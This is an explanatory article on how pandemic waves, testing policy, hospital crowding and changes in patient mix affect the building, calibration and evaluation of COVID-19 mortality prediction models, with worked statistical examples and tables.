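# How pandemic waves, testing policy and patient mix affect COVID-19 mortality prediction models

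## How COVID-19 mortality models are built and judged

A COVID-19 mortality prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a patient with COVID-19 is to die within a given period. Researchers fit it to the records of earlier patients whose outcomes they know. A doctor or the hospital's software then enters a new patient's data and gets back a risk between 0 and 1. By 7 April 2020, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, had already found 66 COVID-19 prediction models, 16 of which predicted death, severe illness or length of stay in people who had the disease. Many later models draw on hospital and case records from 2020 to 2022, when infections, testing rules, patients, treatments and the virus itself all changed within months. As a result, the patients on whom a hospital might use a model often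 differed from those whose records were used to fit it.

### Inputs, outputs and types of model

Most inputs are things that hospitals already measure on arrival. The simplest models add up points, as does the 4C Mortality Score, which Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) published in *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*. They started with 41 candidate measurements in 35,463 British hospital patients and kept eight: age, sex, number of other diseases, breathing rate, blood oxygen, level of consciousness, and the blood levels of urea (a sign of kidney trouble) and C-reactive protein (a sign of inflammation). The maximum score is 21. An alert man of 74 with diabetes who breathes 24 times a minute and has an oxygen saturation of 90%, a urea of 8 mmol/L and a C-reactive protein of 120 mg/L would score 14: 6 points for age, 1 for sex, 1 for diabetes, 1 for breathing,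 2 for oxygen, 1 for urea and 2 for C-reactive protein. Among later patients who scored 9 to 14, 31% died in hospital.

Other models take in far more data. The Mayo Clinic model in *COVID-19 Mortality Prediction From Deep Learning* (2021) uses dozens of laboratory values and vital signs from the 72 hours on either side of a patient's first positive test to predict the risk of death within 21 days. Models also differ in the outcome they predict, which may be death in hospital or death within 21, 28 or 90 days. Unlike death within a fixed period, death in hospital excludes patients who go home and die there, and it also depends on how long hospitals keep people.

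Three types of model recur. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here the x's are the patient's values, the β's are the weights and α is a constant. The 4C score is a logistic regression whose weights Knight and colleagues rounded into points. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. A small neural network passes the inputs through one or more layers of weighted sums, each followed by a nonlinear step, so it can represent curved relationships and interactions between inputs that a single weighted sum misses.

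### What the models were for

Wynants and colleagues gave triage as the main purpose of these models, which can help staff decide who needs beds and equipment first when they run short. Knight and colleagues suggested that patients with 3 points or fewer, of whom about 1% died, might be suitable for care outside the hospital, while a high score could prompt more aggressive treatment. Hospitals can also use the models to plan beds and staff, since adding up the predicted risks on a ward gives the expected number of deaths there. Some hospital systems built their own tools, such as the survival calculator of Northwell Health in New York.

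It is unclear how many of these purposes led to routine use. Most of the reports that Wynants and colleagues reviewed in spring 2020 did not describe the intended use, and the reviewers recommended none of the models for practice. The purposes require different kinds of accuracy. Triage requires ranking patients correctly by risk, sending home everyone below a 2% risk requires accurate risk estimates near 2%, and staffing requires an accurate total.

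### Who enters the data

A cohort is the group of patients whose records go into a model. Patients may be included on the basis of a positive test, a hospital admission, or a diagnosis code, the standard label a hospital uses to record an illness. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) uses two cohorts with different inclusion rules. One comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and the other from the electronic health records (EHRs) of a care provider in southwestern Pennsylvania. EHRs are a provider's digital records of diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, drugs and visits. The table compares these two cohorts with the 4C cohort and with the Northwell cohort from *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues,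 2022).

| Cohort | Period | Who enters | Outcome | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues, Britain | Feb–May 2020 | Adults admitted with COVID-19 | Death in hospital | 32.2% |
| Zhou and colleagues, CDC | Mar 2020–May 2022 | Laboratory-confirmed cases in hospital | Death | 20.3% |
| Levy and colleagues, Northwell | Mar 2020–Apr 2022 | Patients admitted with COVID-19 | Death within 28 days | 14.1% |
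| Zhou and colleagues, Pennsylvania | Mar 2020–Feb 2022 | First positive test, in or out of hospital | Death within 90 days | 4.3% |

The highest death rate is more than seven times the lowest. Country and period explain part of the difference, but the rule for who enters a cohort also matters a great deal. Half of the Pennsylvania patients, for example, were tested as outpatients. Exclusions matter too. The Pennsylvania cohort leaves out anyone already in intensive care or on a ventilator at the time of the test, and Levy and colleagues left out patients whose ventilation began before admission.

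A model's constant term reflects the death rate of the cohort it was built on. If the inclusion rule stays the same but the patients who meet it change, an unchanged model's predicted risks become inaccurate. When the rule requires a positive test, the cohort depends on who gets tested. In the 4C study, attending clinicians decided whom to test, without a protocol. A rule that requires hospital admission and a positive test also includes incidental cases, patients who test positive while in hospital for another reason.

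### Ranking, calibration and the other measures

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. Pair every patient who died with every patient who survived, and count the pairs in which the one who died had the higher predicted risk:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half of the ties) / (deaths × survivors)

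A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the share of patients who die. Its simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E). With yᵢ = 1 if patient i died and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ the predicted risk,

O:E = Σyᵢ / Σpᵢ

A value below 1 means that the model predicts too many deaths.

Suppose a model gives ten patients mortality risks of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 20, 30, 35, 40 and 45%, and the patients at 30% and 45% die. Pairing each patient who died with each of the eight survivors gives 16 pairs. The patient at 45% had a higher predicted risk than all eight survivors, and the patient at 30% had a higher risk than six of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. The risks add up to 2.0 expected deaths and two patients died, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) is 1.

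If every risk is doubled, the order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But expected deaths rise to 4.0 and O:E falls to 0.5, so the model now predicts twice as many deaths as occur. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, using a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its risks by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the cut-off for advanced surgery. Good ranking alone therefore cannot justify a discharge threshold or a staffing plan. Yet Wynants and colleagues found that the early COVID-19 reports rarely assessed calibration.

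O:E concerns the average only. Two further numbers come from fitting a small logistic regression to the new patients, with the model's own prediction as the single input:

log(P(death) / (1 − P(death))) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The fitted b is the calibration slope, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, too high for the patients at most risk and too low for those at least risk. To get the calibration intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a alone. The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative value means the predicted risks are too high overall. In the ten-patient example, the intercept is 0 before the doubling and about −1.5 after it.

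Errors in opposite directions can cancel in O:E. Say a model gives 800 patients a risk of 5% and 10% of them die, and gives 200 patients a risk of 40% and 20% of them die. It expects 40 + 80 = 120 deaths and 80 + 40 = 120 occur, so O:E is a perfect 1. The integrated calibration index (ICI) picks up the error. It is the average absolute gap between each patient's predicted risk and the observed risk p̃ᵢ, which the analyst reads off a smooth curve through the data:

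ICI = (1/N) Σ |p̃ᵢ − pᵢ|

Here the ICI is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08, an average absolute error of eight percentage points. The ICI does not show whether predicted risks are too high or too low, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot of observed against predicted risk to any single number.

Positive predictive value (PPV) belongs to a cut-off. Among the patients whom a model flags as high risk, it is the share who die:

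PPV = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

In the 4C validation data, 4,158 patients scored 15 points or more and 2,557 of them died, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 61.5%. PPV depends heavily on how common death is. In this cohort, where 30% of patients died, that cut-off flagged 38% of those who died and 10.2% of those who survived. If it flagged the same shares in a month when only 10% of patients died, the PPV would be 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.092), or about 29%, so more than two thirds of the flagged patients would survive even though the score had not changed.

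### Two ways in which the data can change

Write x for a patient's recorded features and y for the outcome, death or survival. The joint distribution of the two in any month splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is the distribution of patient features. P(y|x) is the risk of death for patients with given features, which a model tries to estimate. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Concept shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(y|x).

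In a hypothetical hospital, patients under 65 have a 2% risk of death and older patients a 20% risk, and a model predicts exactly these risks. In the first month, half of the patients are older, and 11% of all patients die. In the second month, only a fifth are older, and 5.6% die. This is covariate shift, because the patient mix changes while the risk in each age group stays the same. The model still predicts the right number of deaths, so O:E stays at 1. But the AUROC rises from 0.73 to 0.77, because the new mix has a larger share of pairs that are easy to rank. A change in AUROC between two months therefore doesn't prove that the model has become better or worse.

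If the mix then returns to half and half and a new drug cuts older patients' risk of death to 15%, the change in risk is concept shift. The model still predicts that 11% will die, but 8.5% do, so O:E drops to 0.77.

Whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the records contain. If vaccination protects patients, a rise in vaccination is covariate shift when the data include vaccination status. When the data leave it out, patients with identical records die less often than before, which is concept shift. In practice the two often occur together. Zhou and colleagues found that none of the textbook types of shift could be assumed in the medical datasets they studied, and that several could occur at once.

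### The time-agnostic split

Researchers test a model on patients kept out of its training. In a time-agnostic split, they pool patients from the whole study period and assign them at random to a training set and a test set. Zhou and colleagues call training on such a split all-period training. This practice is the norm in the field. Zhou and colleagues found that 21 of 23 papers in the 2022 proceedings of the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning used time-agnostic splits, and the method was unclear in the other two.

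Random assignment gives the training and test sets the same P(x) and the same P(y|x), apart from chance. If either shifted during the study, the training set includes patients from before and after the shift, so the test cannot show how much the shift would harm a model trained only on earlier patients. A model trained this way on the Pennsylvania records would predict deaths in April 2020 using data from other patients that month and from patients in early 2022, so no hospital could have had it at the time.

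Splitting by date avoids this. Knight and colleagues built their score on patients recruited up to 20 May 2020 and tested it on those recruited later. The Mayo Clinic team chose its model on 9,435 patients who first tested positive by 15 December 2020 and tested it on 2,372 who first tested positive in the following six weeks. Each test covers only a few weeks after a single date.

### The US waves, March 2020 to early 2022

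A wave is a rise and fall in infections over weeks or months, and a surge is its high-volume phase. The United States had five main waves in this period. The dates below are national, but timing varied by region. New York's hospitals were fullest in April 2020, while many in the South were fullest that July.

| Wave | National peak | Main variant | Vaccines and treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | April 2020 | Original strain | No vaccine; the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the antiviral remdesivir on 1 May |
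| Summer 2020 | July 2020 | Early descendants of the original strain | A British trial reports in June that the steroid dexamethasone lowers deaths among patients on oxygen or ventilators |
| Winter 2020–21 | January 2021 | Early descendants; alpha spreads from early 2021 | FDA authorizes antibody drugs in November and the first two vaccines in December |
| Delta, summer and autumn 2021 | September 2021 | Delta | All adults eligible for vaccination since April; boosters begin in autumn |
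| Omicron, winter 2021–22 | January 2022 | Omicron | Boosters for all adults; FDA authorizes the antiviral pill Paxlovid in late December |

Levy and colleagues grouped their 34,912 Northwell patients by the variant dominant when they were admitted. Within 28 days, 16.2% of the alpha group had died, compared with 9.7% of the delta group and 8.5% of the omicron group. The alpha figure needs careful interpretation because that group includes everyone admitted from March 2020 until delta took over. It combines patients from the first surge, when doctors had no proven drug, with patients from spring 2021, when many older people had already been vaccinated.

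## How surges and quiet months change the data

The number of people with COVID-19 affects a mortality model even when the virus, the treatments and the kinds of patient stay the same. Surges supply most of the deaths a model learns from. They can pass faster than hospitals can record outcomes, they strain staff and equipment, and they raise everyone's chance of catching the virus.

### Few deaths in quiet months

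Deaths from COVID-19 cluster in surges. Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, treated 7,388 adults with confirmed COVID-19 between 25 August 2020 and 8 May 2021, and 412 of them died. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* (Ebinger, Lan and colleagues, 2022) divides those months into a 107-day winter surge, the 75 days before it and the 75 days after it. The surge accounts for 385 of the deaths, the period before it for 11 and the period after it for 16.

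A test on 11 deaths measures very little. A standard approximation, named after the statisticians James Hanley and Barbara McNeil, gives the standard error of an AUROC, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured value. For an AUROC of A in a test set with n₁ deaths and n₀ survivors,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)  and  Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

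Q₁ approximates the chance that two patients who died both had higher predicted risks than one survivor. Q₂ approximates the chance that one patient who died had a higher predicted risk than two survivors.

The Pennsylvania records hold 35,293 patients and 1,516 deaths over 24 months, an average of about 1,470 patients and 63 deaths a month. Zhou and colleagues keep a quarter of the patients from a model's last training month for testing, which in an average month means about 16 deaths and 352 survivors. Their models reached an AUROC of about 0.93 on these records. With A = 0.93, A² is 0.8649, Q₁ is 0.8692 and Q₂ is 0.8963, so

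SE² ≈ (0.0651 + 15 × 0.0043 + 351 × 0.0314) / (16 × 352) ≈ 0.00198

and the standard error is about 0.044. Few months are average, though. The table adds a quiet month and a surge month, both hypothetical. Its last column gives the 95% confidence interval around a measured AUROC of 0.93, worked out on the log-odds scale so that it cannot go above 1.

| Test set | Deaths | Survivors | Standard error | 95% interval |
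|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet month, a quarter of patients | 4 | 90 | 0.089 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Average month, a quarter of patients | 16 | 352 | 0.044 | 0.78–0.98 |
| Average month, all patients | 63 | 1,407 | 0.022 | 0.87–0.96 |
| Surge month with four times the average volume, all patients | 253 | 5,628 | 0.011 | 0.90–0.95 |

With 4 deaths, a very good model and one that ranks patients no better than chance can produce the same result. Adding survivors hardly reduces this uncertainty because they already far outnumber the deaths. The standard error at this AUROC is roughly 0.18 divided by the square root of the number of deaths, so halving it takes four times as many deaths, and reducing it to 0.01 takes more than 300.

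Zhou and colleagues test each model on all the patients of every later month, as in the lower two rows of the table. Their error bars show how much the AUROC varies over five random splits of the data. The test patients in later months are the same in all five splits, so the bars there reflect differences between the trained models and leave out the chance error shown in the table. They therefore understate the uncertainty in the AUROC swings early in the Pennsylvania data, when samples were small. The CDC file averages about 7,000 deaths a month, so even a tenth of one month's patients gives a standard error of about 0.009 at an AUROC of 0.85. A change of 0.02 between two months may well be real in the national file, but in one provider's records it could easily be chance.

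O:E is just as noisy, because the number of deaths in a month varies by chance with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of the expected number. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, O:E will often be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 when the model predicts 16 deaths, and can be almost anywhere between 0 and 2 when it predicts 4.

Quiet months also make training harder. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on recent data, they used the last four months to have enough deaths. Half of the Pennsylvania patients go into training, so four average months provide about 126 deaths to train on. Four quiet months like the one in the table, with 16 deaths each, would provide 32. The records contain well over a hundred inputs, and a model that fits that many weights to 32 deaths will learn many patterns that are due to chance.

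### Outcomes arrive late

A hospital can record a death on the day it happens, but it can confirm that a patient survived 90 days only after those 90 days have passed. Data with complete 90-day outcomes therefore cover only patients whose follow-up began at least 90 days earlier. This delay would matter little in a slow epidemic, but the Cedars-Sinai surge lasted 107 days, so it was nearly over before the first patients' 90-day outcomes were complete.

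The timeline below uses the dates of that surge, 8 November 2020 to 22 February 2021, and shows a hypothetical hospital refitting a model on four different days.

| Day of refitting | Stage of the surge | Newest patients with a 28-day outcome | Newest patients with a 90-day outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2020 | First day | 11 October | 10 August |
| 1 January 2021 | Near the national peak | 4 December | 3 October |
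| 22 February 2021 | Last day | 25 January | 24 November |
| 23 May 2021 | Three months after the end | 25 April | 22 February |

On 1 January, the training data for a model with a 90-day outcome would have included no surge patients, because the newest complete records dated from five weeks before the surge began. Records for the whole surge would have been complete only on 23 May. A 28-day outcome makes records complete about two months earlier but misses deaths after day 28, so the choice of outcome affects how old the training data will be.

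Including patients before 90 days have passed since their positive test biases the data. Suppose 1,000 people tested positive last month, 100 of them will die within 90 days, and 60 have died so far. If the hospital counts everyone still alive as a survivor, it records a death rate of 6% instead of 10%, and a model trained on these labels will predict too few deaths. Keeping only patients whose 90-day outcome is known is worse, because the only such patients from last month are the 60 who have died.

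Simulations of past deployment can overlook the delay in learning patients' outcomes. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on all data up to and including the month of its simulated deployment. This is far more realistic than splitting the data without regard to time, but for the Pennsylvania records, the training data included 90-day outcomes that a hospital would have learned only three months later.

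### Crowded hospitals

Surges can also make the same patient more likely to die. In a crowded hospital, each nurse has more patients, respiratory equipment runs short, and doctors work on unfamiliar wards with colleagues they do not know.

Kadri and colleagues, a team led from the US National Institutes of Health, measured this in 2021 using the records of 144,116 adults with COVID-19 in 558 US hospitals. According to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths*, the patients entered hospital between March and August 2020, and the team followed them until the end of October. For each hospital and month, the team calculated a surge index, the severity-weighted COVID-19 caseload relative to the number of beds before the pandemic. It then ranked these hospital-months by surge index and compared the odds of death or discharge to a hospice in the more crowded ones with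 the odds in the less crowded half, adjusting for differences in patients' risk. The last column below converts each odds ratio into the risk for a patient whose risk would be 15% without a surge.

| Percentile of the surge index | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | Risk for the example patient |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50th | 1 (reference) | 15.0% |
| 50th–75th | 1.11 (1.01–1.23) | 16.4% |
| 75th–90th | 1.24 (1.12–1.38) | 18.0% |
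| 90th–95th | 1.42 (1.27–1.60) | 20.0% |
| 95th–99th | 1.59 (1.41–1.80) | 21.9% |
| Above 99th | 2.00 (1.69–2.38) | 26.1% |

A model without any measure of crowding predicts a 15% risk of death for this patient in every row. For such a model, strain is a form of concept shift, because patients with identical records face different risks. For patients like this one, O:E in the most crowded hospitals would be about 1.7. Conversely, a model trained mostly on crowded months will tend to predict too many deaths once crowding eases.

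Kadri and colleagues attributed 5,868 of the study's 25,344 deaths (23.2%) to strain, with an interval from 3,584 to 8,171. Death rates fell between March and August at every level of crowding. But crowding was more strongly linked to death from June to August than from March to May, even though doctors by then gave more steroids and chose more carefully whom to put on a ventilator. Inexperience in the first weeks therefore cannot fully explain the link.

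The study is observational, and full hospitals may send home patients whom quieter ones would admit, leaving inpatients who are sicker in ways the records miss. Two findings weaken this explanation somewhat. The association held separately among patients on ordinary wards, in intensive care and on ventilators. Also, in spring 2020 only 4.3% of patients in the most crowded hospitals needed intubation on arrival, against 10% in hospitals without a surge, although staff may also have intubated fewer patients because ventilators were short. The patient mix also changed as the surges moved from the Northeast to the South and West, with Hispanic patients making up 18% of COVID-19 cases in the most crowded percentile in spring and 65% in summer. A surge therefore changes which hospitals and communities supply most of the records in multi-hospital data.

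Later studies mostly found a similar pattern. A follow-up covered 223,380 adults in 620 US hospitals from July to November 2021, when the delta variant was dominant. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave* (2024) reports that surges were associated with higher mortality in all four types of hospital, from those with heart-lung support machines to those with a single intensive care unit and fewer than 200 beds.

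At Cedars-Sinai, which found a bed for every patient who needed advanced care, 6.0% of surge patients died, compared with 2.1% before the surge. The surge patients were older and more often had high blood pressure or diabetes, so part of the rise is covariate shift. But when Ebinger and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and other diseases, the odds ratio for death fell only from 3.07 to 2.64. Surge patients also had more inflammation and slightly lower blood oxygen on arrival, possibly because they had delayed coming to the hospital. The adjustment did not include these measurements, so a model that does, such as the 4C score, would capture some of the remaining difference. Because the comparison group had only 11 deaths, the interval around 2.64 is wide, from 1.46 to 5.27. Ebinger and colleagues also had no staffing data, so they could not test the effect of crowding itself.

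*Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, which covers hospitals in Ontario and Alberta, helps separate the effect of hospital strain from that of sicker patients. A higher surge index was associated with higher 30-day mortality among COVID-19 patients (adjusted odds ratio 1.80) but not among patients with five other conditions. If crowding had harmed everyone's care, the other patients should have done worse too. Either hospitals protected them, or part of the association reflects how ill COVID-19 patients were during surges.

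*Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* covers 415,584 admissions of all kinds to 144 Austrian units. In 2020–2022, patients in units above 100% of capacity had an 18% higher hazard of death than those in units at 76–100%. Over 2013–2022 as a whole, the difference was 6% and could have been due to chance. Crowding probably raises mortality, but the size of the effect varies by hospital and period, so a fixed correction to a model's predictions is unlikely to work everywhere. Hospital occupancy could be a model input, which would turn part of this concept shift into covariate shift.

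### Infection levels and the risk of a whole population

Researchers have tried this approach with another quantity that rises and falls with the waves, the level of infection. It matters most for models that estimate risk for everyone, infected or not, which governments wanted for decisions about social contact and returning to work. For these models,

risk of COVID-19 death = chance of infection × chance of death once infected

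and the chance of infection can change tenfold within weeks.

Williamson, Tazare and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*, tested what happens when a model leaves out changes in infection levels over time. They used OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English general practice records without moving them out of the software supplier's data centre. The data covered 11,972,947 adults living in the community, of whom 7,999 died with COVID-19 on their death certificate between 1 March and 8 June 2020.

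The models predicted death within 28 days in two ways. Approach A ignored infection levels. It followed everyone for 100 days from 1 March and related the timing of deaths to personal features such as age, sex and other diseases. It then calculated each person's risk using the average course of the first 28 days as the baseline. Approach B split the same 100 days into 73 overlapping 28-day studies, each starting one day after the last, and added a measure of current infection at each start date. The researchers tried three measures: estimates from an epidemic model by region and age group, emergency department visits for COVID-19, and suspected cases in general practice.

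They then checked both approaches on three separate 28-day periods. In the table, the C-statistic is a version of the AUROC for data that follow people over time, and approach B uses the epidemic model's estimates.

| Period | Deaths | C-statistic, A | C-statistic, B | Observed risk | Predicted risk, A | Predicted risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, start of the wave | 455 | 0.924 | 0.925 | 0.0038% | 0.0038% | 0.0044% |
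| 2, height of the wave | 4,471 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.0374% | 0.0038% | 0.0354% |
| 3, last 28 days | 1,246 | 0.941 | 0.944 | 0.0104% | 0.0037% | 0.0128% |

Approach A ranked people as well as approach B in every period, but at the height of the wave its O:E was about 10. The arithmetic of the two factors explains why. When a risk is very small, its log odds are almost equal to its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

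log odds of death ≈ log(infection level) + log(personal risk)

A rise in infections adds the same amount to everyone's log odds, so the ranking of people and the C-statistic stay the same. The calibration intercept of approach A, however, was 0.00 in the first period, 2.30 in the second and 1.03 in the third. The model therefore underestimated the odds by a factor of about 10 (e^2.30) in the second period and 2.8 (e^1.03) in the third. The calibration slopes stayed near 1, so in each of these periods the predicted odds were too low by nearly the same factor for everyone.

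High C-statistics also make these models look better than they are, because the scores come largely from the contrast between young and old people. Among people aged 80 and over in the first period, approach A had a C-statistic of only 0.77 for women and 0.65 for men.

Infection levels also rose and fell at different times in different regions. Williamson and colleagues refitted the models leaving out one region at a time, then tested them on that region. At the start of the wave, approach A predicted a 0.0024% risk of death for London, where 0.0102% died. In the last period, the observed risk was 0.0033% in London and 0.0168% in the North West. A hospital network that spans several regions can therefore have one site in a surge and another in a quiet month.

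Approach B was only as good as its measure of infection. When it used emergency visits, it predicted almost four times too many deaths in the first period, because serious illness is rare and hard to count when few people carry the virus. When the researchers left the last 28 days out of the training data and then predicted them, even the version that used the epidemic model's estimates expected nearly twice as many deaths as occurred. The evidence comes from a single wave in England, at a time when the country tested few people. The finding on ranking is likely to hold more widely, since it follows from the multiplication, but good calibration requires a reliable and current measure of infection.

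In hospital data every patient already has the virus, so infection levels affect the death rate less directly. They mainly change which patients appear in the data. For instance, incidental cases are more common when the virus is widespread.

### Waves and seasons

Surges keep coming back, but how well last winter's data suit a model used next winter depends on whether the waves are seasonal. *Seasonality of COVID-19 incidence in the United States* (Shamsa, Shamsa and Zhang, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of the word: that cases peak in a particular part of the calendar year, or that peaks recur at regular intervals. Zhou and colleagues describe "a seasonality" in the monthly number of patients that reflects surges, but their data cover too short a period to establish a yearly pattern.

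The Pennsylvania records, for example, run from March 2020 to February 2022 and contain two summers and two winters. Suppose an analyst wants to separate the effect of winter on the risk of death from the effects of the variants:

log odds of death = base + winter effect + delta effect + omicron effect

This equation has four unknowns and is fitted to four averages, one for each of the two summers and two winters, so it fits perfectly whether or not it is correct. Delta and omicron each dominate only one wave, and that wave is needed to estimate the variant's effect. The winter effect therefore depends entirely on comparing winter 2020–21 with summer 2020. Those two waves also differed in treatment, the spread of alpha and the arrival of the first vaccines, and adding an unknown for any of these would leave the equation without a unique solution. Monthly data add some detail but do not remove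 the problem, because vaccination and variants also changed with the calendar. A model can confuse these effects without anyone noticing. For example, the inputs for the CDC data include the month, but the file contains only two Januaries, one before most people could get a vaccine and one at the peak of omicron.

Longer records show a repeating pattern. In *Seasonal trends in COVID-19 cases, hospitalizations, and mortality*, Wiemken, Khan and colleagues (2023) concluded from United States and European data that the disease peaks in the usual winter season for respiratory viruses. Most later work finds two peaks a year. In *Semiannual seasonality of COVID-19 with alternating peaks in winter and summer*, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted eight waves worldwide between March 2020 and February 2023, alternating between winter and summer.

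In *Estimated COVID-19 Periodicity* (2025), Rose, Paden and colleagues at the CDC found the same pattern in the share of US laboratory tests that were positive from October 2020 to September 2024. Positivity peaked in July–September and December–February, and those six months had 65% of detections. Cycles of 52 and 26 weeks accounted for less than half (43%) of the variation. The researchers also detected a two-year cycle, which they think may come from the single huge omicron surge, so even four years of data may not be enough to distinguish a one-off wave from a recurring one.

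The causes are still in dispute. Rose and colleagues stress the virus's evolution, since one new variant typically took over shortly before a peak, at least until 2023. Rubin, Bushman and colleagues studied US case counts up to March 2023 in *Seasonal forcing and waning immunity drive the sub-annual periodicity* (2026) and found that variants changed the size of waves more than their timing. States with cold winters had a strong yearly cycle, while Florida, Georgia and Louisiana had two waves of similar size each year. In their simulations, seasonal changes in transmission could not produce several waves a year, but immunity that fades sharply within about half a year could. They acknowledge that the effects of new variants and fading immunity are hard to tell apart, because both make people susceptible again. They also note that earlier analyses covering only one or two waves reveal little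 about long-run patterns.

The seasonal pattern has since become less regular. CDC's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) reports that hospitalizations peak in both summer and winter, but that many US regions have had one wave a year instead of two in the past two years. It projected a larger summer wave in the South and West, which had a mild winter, than in the Northeast and Midwest. The latest winter peak was also lower than the summer peak before it. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, weekly hospitalizations per 100,000 people peaked at 4.2 in January 2025, 2.6 in September 2025 and 2.0 in January 2026. The agency's possible explanations include immunity from the summer infections and less testing in hospitals.

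In August 2026 Deseret News (2026) reported speculation that the main COVID-19 season had moved to summer, while health officials maintained that there had always been two peaks. A CDC official told the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) in September that activity still peaks regionally in summer and winter, with the higher peak in winter. That pattern fits the years since 2021–22 as a group but not the latest year. For the winter of 2026–27, CDC's *Respiratory Illnesses Data Channel* forecasts a season much like the last.

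Calendar month is therefore a poor stand-in for case volume in a model, and smaller peaks again leave few deaths for measuring a model's performance. At 2.0 hospitalizations a week per 100,000 people, an area of 1.8 million, about the size that Cedars-Sinai serves, would have about 36 admissions a week. If 8.5% of these patients died, as in Northwell's omicron group, there would be about 13 deaths in a full month at the peak. That is fewer than the 16 in a quarter of an average Pennsylvania month in 2020–2022. With 13 deaths, an AUROC of 0.93 would have a standard error of about 0.05.

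## How testing policy decides who counts as a COVID-19 patient

The recorded size of a wave and the death rate among recorded patients both depend on how many infected people get tested. The rules for who could get a test changed several times in the spring of 2020 alone.

### Who got a test, from 2020 to 2023

In March 2020 the United States had too few tests, and doctors kept them mainly for people who were seriously ill or at high risk. On 10 March, CDC's *Lab Advisory* (2020) suggested giving priority to hospitalized patients with symptoms, older and chronically ill people with symptoms, and people who fell ill after close contact with a patient. A week later, the Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) also ranked patients, citing the shortage of rapid tests (*COVID-19 Prioritization of Diagnostic Testing*, 2020). According to Medical Xpress' *IDSA issues recommendations for COVID-19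 testing* (2020), the first of its four tiers included intensive-care patients with unexplained viral pneumonia or respiratory failure. *Priorities for Testing Patients with Suspected COVID-19 Infection* (2020), a chart on the website of Bay County, Michigan, puts hospitalized patients in the first group and most people with mild symptoms in the third, to be tested "as resources allow". It lists people without symptoms as "non-priority". A cohort tested under such rules consists largely of inpatients and has a high death rate.

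Community testing widened within weeks. The 3 May version of CDC's *Evaluating and Testing Persons for Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2020) made anyone with symptoms a priority for testing, even if their only symptom was a sore throat. It also prioritized some people without symptoms, such as residents of homeless shelters and care homes whom health departments chose to screen. Wider testing adds many mild cases to a cohort but few deaths, so the death rate falls.

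The May list also gave hospitalized patients high priority without mentioning symptoms, although health workers and care-home residents needed symptoms to qualify. Many hospitals later tested everyone they admitted, so a cohort of their inpatients with positive tests includes people who came in for an operation or to give birth.

Home tests had the opposite effect to community testing, removing mild cases from the data again because most home results never reach a health record. The FDA authorized the first home test sold without a prescription in December 2020, and the federal government began mailing free tests to households in January 2022. People who get worse after a positive home test may not have a recorded test until several days into the illness, so their 28-day or 90-day outcome period also starts later.

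In December 2022 the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America, a professional body for hospital infection control, advised against routine screening of patients without symptoms. A hospital that stops screening misses many incidental cases, so its COVID-19 cohort becomes smaller and sicker. The federal public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and CDC then stopped publishing a national count of cases. Without case reports, researchers no longer have a useful cohort of all confirmed cases, and most of the patients they can still study are hospital patients.

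These dates are only a guide, because state and local health departments could adapt CDC's advice and each hospital set its own admission rules. Data from several hospitals can therefore include patients tested under two or three different policies in the same month.

### One thousand infected people

Suppose 1,000 people catch the virus. Of these, 100 become severely ill and 20 of them die, while 900 become mildly ill and 9 of them die. Everyone who is severely ill gets tested, but the share of mildly ill people who get tested depends on policy.

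The table follows two simple predictors. The first, a model fitted when testing reached 10% of mild cases, gives everyone the average risk at that time, 11%. The second, the rule "severe or not", ranks every severe patient above every mild one.

| Mild cases tested | Recorded cases | Recorded deaths | Death rate | O:E of the 11% model | AUROC of "severe or not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 20.0% | 1.82 | 0.50 |
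| 10% | 190 | 20.9 | 11.0% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 550 | 24.5 | 4.5% | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| All | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% | 0.26 | 0.80 |

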